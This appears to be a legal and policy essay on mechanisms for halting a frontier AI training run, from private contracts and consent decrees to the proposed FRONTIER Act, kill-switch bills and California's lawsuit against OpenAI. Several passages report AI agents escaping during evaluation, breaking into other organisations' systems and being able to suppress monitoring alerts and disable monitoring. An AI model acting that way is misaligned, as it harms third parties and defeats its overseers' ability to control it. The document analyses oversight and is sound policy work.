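If Larkfield made its promise in a contract, Calder could sue for breach. American courts normally award damages meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. Calder has received its fee and sells nothing that depends on the halt, so its financial loss is close to zero. The people the run endangers may have much more at stake, but they didn't sign the contract.

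A judge can order a company to do what it promised if money would be an inadequate remedy. Calder has a decent argument that it would be, since nobody can put a price on an unsafe run. But to get an order within 29 days, before a full trial, Calder would generally have to show that it was likely to win and that it would itself suffer harm that a later judgment couldn't repair. The judge would also weigh the public interest and the cost to Larkfield, which would lose about $1.4 million a day on idle chips. A judge who couldn't tell whether Calder's alarm was justified might well hesitate to grant the order.

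The two sides could try to solve this by agreeing in advance that Larkfield will pay $100 million if it ignores a halt. But courts refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the likely loss, and Calder's loss is tiny.

A better solution is a halt that doesn't depend on Larkfield's cooperation. Northmere, which owns the data centre, could agree with both sides to cut off Larkfield's chips when Calder gives notice. Larkfield would then have to persuade a judge to order a restart, and the run would stay stopped while it tried. Nothing that OpenAI or its assessors have disclosed about their November agreements gives the assessors the power to halt training.

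### A condition of a licence or public contract

The government can also require a company's agreement in exchange for something the company wants. In the Sixth Circuit's *Herschfus v. City of Oak Park, Mich* (2025), a landlord refused to sign a form agreeing to an inspection of his rental homes. The city refused to renew his licence rather than force its way in. When he kept renting anyway, it fined him $195 for a first offence and $295 for a second, and then brought misdemeanour charges.

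If Larkfield needed a licence to train above 10^26 FLOP, and the licence let Calder halt the run, the government could respond to a refusal in the same way. Larkfield could withdraw its agreement at any time by giving up the licence, but would then have no right to continue the run. How well this worked would depend on the size of the penalty, because fines of the size landlords face would barely affect a developer spending $1.4 million a day on chips.

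A public contract gives the government less power over a company that doesn't need the government's business. If Larkfield sold models to the Navy under a contract that let officials halt its large runs, it could still refuse to halt a run and finish it. The Navy could then cancel the contract and perhaps keep Larkfield out of future ones.

Companies have also disputed what such contracts cover. Hewlett-Packard let government auditors see records of its sales prices but not its production costs. The government sued, and the trial court ruled against the company (*Hewlett-Packard Company v. United States*). Merck, a drug company, refused a similar demand in August 1974 and then went to court. The dispute lasted until 1983, when the U.S. Supreme Court held that the auditors could see the direct costs of making the drugs, but not research spending and other overheads that Merck hadn't charged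 to the contracts. A developer could make a similar argument about research that it hadn't charged to a government customer.

### A court-approved settlement

If a state sued Larkfield, as California has sued OpenAI, the two sides might settle and ask the judge to turn their agreement into an order, known as a consent decree. The state could then respond to Larkfield's refusal by asking the judge to hold the company in contempt. The judge could fine Larkfield for each day the run continued, doubling the fine daily.

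Larkfield could not withdraw from the decree on its own. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), it would have to persuade the judge that circumstances had changed significantly. A rival's faster progress probably wouldn't be enough if Larkfield had expected it when it signed. Calder would normally have to rely on the state to enforce the decree, since people outside the lawsuit generally can't.

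A consent decree may also give broader relief than the court could have awarded after a trial, as the Supreme Court held in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986). A judge who found that Larkfield had created a public nuisance might be unwilling to put an outsider in charge of its training, but could approve such a term if Larkfield had agreed to it.

The wording matters because many settlements only end the lawsuit. Under *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life* (1994), a federal court can't automatically enforce a settlement after dismissing the case. It can if its order includes the terms or expressly retains authority over them. Otherwise, Larkfield's promise is a contract, and the state has the same difficulties as Calder.

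### A commitment that a regulator makes binding

The last form exists under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. When the European Commission makes a developer's commitments binding, it also declares that it has no further grounds for action. Larkfield can withdraw its offer until the Commission makes that decision, but afterwards it would have to ask the Commission to change the decision or challenge it in the EU's courts.

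The Commission could probably fine Larkfield for refusing the halt, though neither Article 93 nor Article 101 lets it switch off the machines. Article 101 permits fines for ignoring a measure "requested under Article 93", so Larkfield might reply that it had offered the measure and nobody had requested it. That argument is rather weak, because the Commission could also accuse Larkfield of breaching its general duty to reduce systemic risks.

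EU competition law has no such gap. In 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking a binding commitment to offer Windows users a choice of browsers. In a 2010 case about the diamond producer Alrosa, the EU's Court of Justice held that companies offering commitments accept that these may go beyond what the Commission could have imposed. If that reasoning applies to the AI Act, Larkfield could give the Commission control over its training that the Act itself might not provide.

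### Consent to a search

Larkfield might also agree to let officials look at its records. American law on this kind of consent comes mostly from traffic stops.

In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held that consent to a search must be voluntary, which judges decide from all the circumstances. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person knew they could refuse, but officials may not coerce consent, even by an implied threat. In that case, a police officer had stopped a car and asked one of the men in it whether he could search it. The man said, "Sure, go ahead," and police found three stolen checks under a seat.

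A company with its own lawyers would find it hard to claim that it hadn't understood its choice. Larkfield would have a better argument if an official had claimed to already have a warrant, because the Supreme Court rejected consent obtained that way in *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968).

In *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the scope of consent depends on what a reasonable person would have understood from the conversation. A driver who had let police search his car for drugs had therefore also let them open a paper bag on the floor. The Court thought the same consent probably would not allow police to break open a locked briefcase. By analogy, if Larkfield let an official check how much compute a run had used, the official could read the chip logs but not the reward code.

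People can usually withdraw consent during a search, but they must do so clearly. In *United States v. Nguyen Ho* (2024), the Ninth Circuit explained that no special words are necessary, but that showing impatience or reluctance isn't enough. The law firm Post & Schell describes a case in which the Third Circuit put the burden of proving withdrawal on the person who had consented. The man had spoken at a normal volume while the officer was some distance away beside a noisy highway, and the court held that he had not withdrawn his consent. If Larkfield wants to withdraw its consent, it should email the official to say so.

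Withdrawing consent makes no difference if the official has another legal basis for the search. *Criminal Law—No Right to Revoke and Avoid Search* (Gulley, 2009) discusses a Ninth Circuit ruling that passengers can't revoke consent to airport screening because the screening is an administrative search. If Congress passed a valid inspection law for AI training, Larkfield's consent might not matter either.

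A government contract can also make consent harder to withdraw. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Zap v. United States* (1946), Zap, an aeronautical engineer, had a contract to test aircraft wings for the Navy, which paid his costs plus a fixed fee. He paid a test pilot $2,500 but claimed $4,000, using a cheque made out for the larger sum. His contract kept his accounts open to the government "at all times", and in 1942 FBI agents working with Navy officials spent several weeks going through them. Zap protested when he returned to town, but the agents continued with his staff's help, and his bookkeeper gave them the cheque.

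The Court held that Zap had waived any claim to privacy in these records "in order to obtain the government's business". His protest therefore didn't end the audit the way a driver's protest can end a roadside search. The Court also noted that the agents had come during business hours, used no force and had his employees' cooperation. It is less clear how it would have ruled if the employees had locked the agents out.

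Besides Zap's contract, the U.S. Supreme Court cited a 1926 law that opened aircraft contractors' factories and books to government inspection, so the case is weaker evidence of what a contract can do alone. The Court vacated its judgment in 1947 on other grounds, but the Sixth Circuit still cited the case in 2025 as an example of a condition the government may impose.

### Does agreement turn coercion into cooperation?

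Supporters of oversight by agreement could argue that Larkfield has no grounds to complain when someone halts its run:

1. Oversight is coercive only if somebody imposes it on a company against its will.
2. Larkfield agreed to let an outsider halt its run.
3. Larkfield was free to refuse.
4. The halt falls within what Larkfield agreed to.
5. Larkfield's agreement was still in force when the outsider acted on it.

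The halt would therefore be cooperation, and it would need no other legal basis.

Courts have not tested this argument on AI training, but older cases suggest where it is weak. The rules on scope and withdrawal are a fairly good guide to whether the agreement covers the halt and still applies. The claim that a company can't be coerced into something it once accepted is more doubtful. When a judge fines Larkfield daily until it stops, Larkfield is plainly acting against its will, even though its earlier agreement justifies the compulsion.

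Most real disputes would probably be about whether Larkfield was free to refuse. One useful test is whether refusing would have left it worse off. A developer that declined voluntary certification under California's SB 813 would be no worse off than it is today. But if Congress banned large training runs without a licence, a developer that rejected the licence's terms could no longer do training runs that it is free to do now.

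### Conditions on licences and permits

The Constitution limits what the government can ask people to give up in return for a benefit. Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of his land in Florida, and a water agency would approve his plan only if he shrank it or paid for work on public wetlands elsewhere. He refused, and the agency denied the permit. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court held that such demands must be connected to the harm the project would do and roughly proportionate to it. The rule applies even when the owner refuses and the government takes nothing.

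If courts applied this test to AI licences, a power to halt a run after an agent escaped would probably pass, because it addresses the danger directly. Requiring Larkfield to hand over all its engineers' private messages would be harder to justify. But *Koontz* was about land, and the rules for other benefits are much less settled. The Sixth Circuit quoted a legal scholar who called the line between lawful and unlawful conditions "famously opaque".

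A developer might not have to wait for an inspection before suing. In the Ninth Circuit's *Stavrianoudakis v. USFWS* (2024), falconers challenged a California rule that required them to agree to unannounced inspections to get a licence. Nobody had inspected them under the current rules, but the court held that having to choose between a licence and their Fourth Amendment rights was itself an injury. It didn't decide whether the condition was lawful. The landlord in Oak Park won the same argument about his right to sue but lost his case. His city's rules let landlords insist on a warrant for later inspections, and an AI licensing law with a similar option would be easier to defend.

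*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the best precedent for how courts would treat a developer's trade secrets. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its research data to get approval to sell pesticides. The Supreme Court held that the government could use and disclose data Monsanto submitted after Congress had announced those terms, because the company knew the terms and chose to apply. But between 1972 and 1978 the law had promised to keep certain trade secrets confidential, and the Court held that breaking that promise could be a taking of property, for which the government must pay.

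The government can therefore ask for a lot when a company applies for approval, but changing the terms later may be expensive. If Larkfield gave the government its reward code under a promise of secrecy and Congress then ordered its publication, Larkfield might win compensation. It probably couldn't stop the publication, because the Court refused to block the disclosure in Monsanto's case.

Larkfield could answer that training a model isn't a benefit granted by the government. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), officials argued that raisin growers had accepted a duty to hand over part of their crop by choosing to sell raisins. The Supreme Court disagreed. It treated selling raisins as an ordinary business activity and distinguished Monsanto's case, which involved permission to sell dangerous chemicals. A court would have to decide whether training frontier AI is more like selling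 raisins or selling pesticides, and the July attack would help the government argue that it is more like selling pesticides.

### Informal pressure

Officials can also obtain an agreement through pressure, without offering a licence or contract. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission began writing to book distributors about publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the publications named in the letters. The commission argued that it had only given advice, but in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court held that its conduct was unconstitutional censorship.

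The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's top insurance regulator had offered to go easy on Lloyd's, an insurance market, over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously let the case go ahead. Lower courts had long disagreed about which kinds of "jawboning", or informal pressure by officials on private companies, break the rule. *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026) argues that *Vullo* should end the disagreement. AEI's *Will the First Amendment Affect the Midterms?* draws the line between persuasion and threats, and discusses public worry about pressure on AI companies.

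The threat need not be about speech rules. *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight* (Grossi, 2026) discusses an AI company that told the federal government its models weren't safe for autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", and the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Grossi considers this punishment for protected speech. Other developers may now wonder what will happen to them if they refuse a request, which makes it harder to tell whether their later agreements are voluntary.

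*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* both protect speech, so they would help Larkfield most if an official were trying to control its models' outputs or what its staff publish. A demand to halt a training run for safety reasons has a much weaker connection to speech. If an official threatened to block an unrelated merger unless Larkfield opened its records, Larkfield would do better to argue that its consent to the search was involuntary. Its complaint would be much weaker if the official had only said she would apply for a warrant she was entitled to.

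### When does a private auditor act for the state?

The government can't avoid the Fourth Amendment by getting a private company to do the searching. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules that required railways to test their workers' blood and urine after serious accidents. The rules also allowed, but didn't require, breath and urine tests after some other incidents. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment covered even the optional tests, because the government had removed legal obstacles to testing, made clear that it wanted the tests and given itself a right to the results.

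Apollo's assessment of OpenAI has none of these features. An auditor under the Illinois law comes closer, because the state requires the audit and receives the report. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would come closer still, because the government would license it, approve its methods and receive its reports.

It is still uncertain how a court would rule. Courts have often held that a company doesn't become part of the government just because the law regulates it heavily. Larkfield would also be choosing its own auditor, whereas the railway workers had no say in who tested them. Larkfield's engineers might have a better claim than the company if an auditor searched their private messages at the state's insistence.

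Even if a court treated an auditor as an agent of the state, the audit could be lawful. In *Skinner*, the Court allowed the tests without warrants because railway safety was important and the evidence would soon leave the workers' bodies. In an AI audit, the auditor would probably face limits on what it could search, or Larkfield would get a chance to object to a judge first.

Government pressure can also make a company's decision count as the government's. The accounting firm KPMG stopped paying for its employees' legal defence while prosecutors were considering charges against the firm. In *United States v. Stein* (2008), a federal appeals court attributed this decision to the prosecutors' pressure and upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 people. If officials pushed Larkfield to search its staff's phones, a court might treat that search as the government's too.

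Cloud companies raise a similar problem. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu argues that compelling them to give the government access to their customers' data could be an unconstitutional search, particularly if the customers had encrypted it. If Lu is right, Northmere could agree to help Calder halt a run, but a law forcing Northmere to open Larkfield's encrypted files would face a serious constitutional challenge.

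### How much power can a legislature give a private verifier?

Congress might want a private verifier to do more than report, such as halt dangerous training runs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains the main constitutional limit, which is that the federal government can't give a private body public power without supervising how it uses it. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and their workers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it approved a system in which coal producers proposed minimum prices, because a federal commission could change or reject them.

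The Court made the rule easier to meet in 2025, in a case about telephone subsidies. A private company calculated figures that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to set what phone companies had to pay. The challengers said the FCC simply approved whatever the company sent. The Court held that requiring FCC approval of the company's recommendations was enough, however readily the FCC gave it.

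Enforcement powers are more controversial, and two federal appeals courts disagree about whether a private authority that polices doping in horse racing can have them. A federal law lets the authority investigate, impose fines and sue. The FTC can reverse its penalties, but usually only after they have taken effect. The Fifth Circuit held that this gave the authority too much power. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law, partly because the FTC could write rules requiring the authority to get permission first. The Congressional Research Service reported in September that both sides' requests for Supreme Court review were pending.

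The disagreement affects Calder's power to halt a training run. Suppose Congress let a licensed verifier stop Larkfield immediately, and the government reviewed the decision a month later. Even if Larkfield won the review, it would have wasted about $42 million in computing. The Fifth Circuit would probably reject such a law, while the Sixth might accept it if the government could overrule the verifier quickly.

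The Cato Institute (2026) discusses an alternative based on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Independent technical organisations would write the standards and test the models, while a public agency kept control of the most important decisions. However, FINRA's position has become less secure. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track process before the Securities and Exchange Commission could review the decision. An order halting a training run would raise the same worry, because it would harm the company before the order was reviewed.

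The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem because the Secretary of Commerce, not the verifier, would issue any emergency order. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, and could consult expert panels about licensing. Congress could make halts faster without giving verifiers the final word by requiring an official to be on call to approve or reject a verifier's recommendation within hours.

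Larkfield's private contract with Calder doesn't raise the delegation problem, because Calder's power to halt the run comes from Larkfield, not Congress. But if Congress banned large training runs by any developer that hadn't signed such a contract, a court would probably ask whether Calder was really using the government's power.

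## Who can order a training run stopped?

Unless a developer has an agreement like Larkfield's with Calder, only an official or a judge can make it stop a training run. No American statute plainly gives an official that power. Several bills in Congress would, and California has asked a court to make OpenAI change how it develops and tests its models. In June 2026 the federal government used export law to cut off two models already on sale.

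### What an order could stop

If an official stopped Larkfield's run, the company would lose the work since its last checkpoint, probably a few hours' worth. It would keep the checkpoint, and its staff could start using that version of the model the same afternoon unless the order also barred internal use. An order limited to training also would not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, because those agents escaped during an evaluation.

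Blocking a release keeps a model from customers but doesn't stop the developer from using it to run AI agents inside the company. A recall happens after release and works only if the model runs on the developer's own servers. The European Commission can restrict or recall models under the AI Act, but its power over unreleased models is doubtful.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or deployment. The Secretary would have to find that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and give the facts and reasons in writing. If the Secretary had published methods for judging such risks, the Secretary would have to apply them in making the finding. The Secretary would consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule the Under Secretary.

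The bill text published by the U.S. House of Representatives defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Since a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material, a literal reading would let the Secretary act on a present risk of a disaster that could be years away. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, objects that the government could see a lot but act only on large events. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve no harm, and none of these would justify an order unless there were also a catastrophic risk. The objection is weaker if the literal reading is right, because agents that keep breaking into other companies' systems arguably present a catastrophic risk before they do much damage.

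The government might also lack the power to stop Larkfield's run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP for most of its length. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" using more than 10^26 FLOP, and Larkfield doesn't pass that point until day 96 of 125. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts such a run, so the government could argue that its power begins then too, but Larkfield would have the better argument based on the bill's wording.

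### The timeline of one order

Suppose Larkfield is large enough to need a licensed verifier. On day 100 of the run, the verifier concludes that the agents pose an imminent catastrophic risk and alerts the Secretary within the bill's 72-hour deadline. On day 103, with 22 days of training left, the Secretary issues a provisional order.

A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip these steps if the risk is too imminent to allow them. The table shows the slowest route after the order is issued, in which Larkfield waits until the last day to ask for a hearing.

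| Days after the order | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect and Larkfield stops training |
| 3 | Deadline for the Secretary to send the order to Congress |
| 10 | Deadline for Larkfield to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to decide the case |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one, which Larkfield can challenge in court |
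| 55 | If Larkfield sued on day 45, deadline for the court to set a schedule |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

Larkfield would lose about $65 million on idle chips by day 45 and about $190 million by day 135. It could shorten the wait by asking for a hearing on day 1. The Secretary would then have to decide by day 31 and issue a final order within a week of the decision, or the provisional order would lapse. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts, but can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days per renewal, with a new finding each time.

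Larkfield would get only limited review. A hearing officer chosen by the Secretary could run the hearing, but the government would have to disclose its evidence and show that it was "adequate". No court could review the provisional order separately, except to hear a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. A federal court in Washington could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but it wouldn't decide for itself whether the run was dangerous. Filing a lawsuit wouldn't suspend the order. The Secretary would publish final orders, with redactions, but wouldn't have to publish provisional ones, so the public might not learn for weeks that a run had stopped.

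An order can be narrower than a full stop. For instance, it could let Larkfield continue if it disconnected the agents from the internet. The order must state the conditions for ending it, including any correction that would remove the risk, and the Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met. It would normally also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, because Larkfield could otherwise transfer the same abilities to a model with a different name. Northmere, the data centre's owner, would also be bound if it knew about the order and helped Larkfield get round it.

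Defying an order could cost Larkfield $10 million a day, about seven times what it would lose by leaving its chips idle. Anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to 10 years. The U.S. Attorney General could also have a court enforce the order without proving irreparable harm, which Calder would have had to prove to enforce its contract in time.

### Corrections and kill switches

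Section 8 covers only extreme risks. The American AI Security Act, proposed in November, would give the government broader power to require corrections, through the National Security Agency's recommendations. But the agency's review comes just before release, so it wouldn't stop a training run.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would require companies to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July. According to Broadband Breakfast, companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

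The bill would probably not cover Larkfield's run. The run costs more than the bill's threshold of $100 million in computing, but the bill covers only systems that are offered to others and that earned a company at least $500 million in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it might not have covered that attack, which began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

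In September a group of senators discussed giving the commerce secretary power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Two weeks later the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

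Some members of Congress want to stop training without waiting for evidence about a particular run. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until the government had created an agency to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. Khanna's bill would also impose criminal penalties on employees who disable technical safeguards.

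None of these bills is likely to become law soon. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

### California's vetoed shutdown duty

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which did not become law. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly shut down the training run, the model and every version of it under the developer's control. Data centre owners would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers training such models. The attorney general could have asked a court to order a halt, but no official could have ordered one directly under the bill. Where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty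 could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or about $18 million for Larkfield's run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Critics worried most about open models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that people would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if its developer might have to shut it down. Lawmakers responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. This answered much of the objection, but it also meant the duty would not cover copies that others had downloaded or stolen.

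Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The second objection looks weaker after the July attack, which happened before the main model had any customers. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, contains no shutdown requirement.

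### California's suit against OpenAI

California's 16 November lawsuit against OpenAI offers a way to control training without a new AI law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

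California's first claim is under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The examples IBTimes UK lists include access to non-public data on Australian government websites and administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

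The other claim is that OpenAI's unsafe development is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's view that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable". The complaint also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including one in early October that agents deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

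OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out for an industry-wide problem. A spokesperson said in a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and would keep working with the attorney general. The attorney general's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

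Nuisance claims against companies have had mixed results. California courts used nuisance law to make paint manufacturers pay to remove lead paint from homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a company's marketing of opioids. Florida had already used it against OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, an approach The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* called unusual. California's case is easier in one respect because it concerns what OpenAI's own agents did. OpenAI could still argue that isolated break-ins, however serious, didn't harm the community as a whole. The Unfair Competition Law claim looks safer because it doesn't require that kind of harm.

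The state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's company and the foundation that oversees it. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, which is less than Larkfield spends on chips in seven hours. If the judge counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the July attack as a violation, the penalties would total $88 million.

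An injunction would matter more than the penalties. The suit would force OpenAI to implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Those requirements would not stop training unless OpenAI couldn't meet them. But a judge could also ban OpenAI from running agents with reduced safeguards until an independent expert had tested the sandbox, which would halt some training in the meantime.

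The order's wording could also affect when it took effect. In California, an appeal usually suspends an injunction that requires a company to do something new, such as build a monitoring system, but not one that forbids it to do something. The state could ask for a preliminary injunction before trial. If it showed that it would probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, California courts would presume that the public stood to lose more than OpenAI, and OpenAI would have to rebut that presumption. A judge would still need time to understand the technology well enough to write a workable order, so a lawsuit works much better against a company's continuing practices than against a single run with 22 days left.

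### The order against Anthropic

The fastest shutdown so far resulted from an order under export law. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not reliably screen its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Tech Policy Press, *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*).

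Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass a model's safeguards. According to Just Security, it considered the weakness minor and common to other models. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports.

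Lawyers disagree about whether the order was lawful. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. A Harvard Law Review blog essay notes that the department cited a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology, but that export rules exempt software already widely available. The essay also questions what was exported, since a foreigner who queries a model on an American server never receives its parameters.

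The June order concerned access to finished models, but a similar order could disrupt training. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. If 40% of Larkfield's training team were foreign, such an order could bar them from working on the run. The American engineers could legally continue, but Larkfield might have to pause the run without the others.

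### Could older emergency laws reach a run in Texas?

The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to make developers report their training, also lets the president decide how companies use materials, services and facilities needed for national defence. Commerce Department rules under the act describe orders that prohibit the use of particular facilities or divert them to another purpose. A lawyer who reads the act broadly could argue that the president may move Larkfield's 30,000 chips to defence work or forbid their use for training.

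On the narrower reading, Congress passed the act to get things produced, so the government can take chips it needs but can't take them to keep them idle because it fears what they might make. This reading seems better, though "national defense" is a broad term in the act and courts often defer to presidents on security. In 1952, however, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

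The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 fits worse. It lets the president block transactions in an emergency, but the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad and the property must involve some foreign interest. If Larkfield is an American company training its own model in Texas, the threat is domestic. The government could point to foreign shareholders or the risk of a foreign state stealing the model, but these are indirect grounds if the reason for stopping the run is that its agents keep escaping.

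The 1977 act applies more easily to foreign customers. The Commerce Department relied on it in January 2024 when it proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who used their data centres to train large models. But the act has an exception for information and "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok in 2020. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests the Court would be wary of another new use.

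The FRONTIER Act would settle part of this argument. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes section 8 as the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The president could not use either emergency law for that purpose. But if an official gave a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreigners, the limit might not apply, so the bill might not have prevented the June order.

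Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (EIN Presswire, 2026) quotes the company as wanting a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Section 8 would come much closer to such a process than the June letter did.

### The pauses developers imposed on themselves

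When training stopped in 2026, it was because developers chose to stop it. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

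These partial pauses covered reinforcement learning and testing, so pretraining could continue. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after its announcement.

OpenAI's pause after the escape of 20 September was broader. Besides stopping the run involved, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. It could still work with less capable models and train without tools. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so it would decide for itself when that condition was met, whereas section 8 would require the government to state the conditions in writing.

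Outsiders had no good way to confirm any of these pauses. Neither company's embedded assessors had started work, and outsiders could have learned little from electricity use. To check a similar pause at Larkfield, someone would need its chip logs and a complete list of its runs. In June, by contrast, any of Anthropic's customers could see within minutes that Fable 5 was no longer available.

The pauses are still some evidence that developers will stop even when doing so sets them back. But they came after the damage, and each company decided for itself how much danger justified a pause. Before the July attack, OpenAI's responders had judged that stopping was unnecessary.

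### Should the hearing come before or after the stop?

A hearing before an order protects Larkfield from a mistaken stop but lets the agents keep running while lawyers argue. Suppose the hearing and decision take 40 days. If p is the chance that the run will cause a catastrophe in that time, H the harm it would do and C the cost of an unnecessary stop, it is better to stop first when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

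Forty days of idle chips cost Larkfield about $58 million. For a catastrophe costing $1 billion, stopping first is worthwhile if p is above about 5%. If a rival's gain during the delay would cost Larkfield another $500 million, the threshold rises to about 36%. But if the catastrophe would cost $500 billion, the threshold is about 0.1%, even with the rival's gain included. The threshold therefore depends most on the estimate of H, which is also the hardest number to check.

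American courts have long allowed officials to act first in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy spoiled poultry before a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors immediately shut down mining that put the public in imminent danger. Mine owners could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. Larkfield might wait 30 days for a decision under section 8 and longer for a judge. It could reasonably cite the mining case to argue that this is too slow to be constitutional.

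Later review can end a mistaken stop but can't recover the lost weeks, and the FRONTIER Act provides no compensation for a mistaken order. Congress could reduce the damage by requiring a decision on temporary relief within five days, as in the mining law, and by telling the Secretary to try narrower restrictions first where they would be safe.

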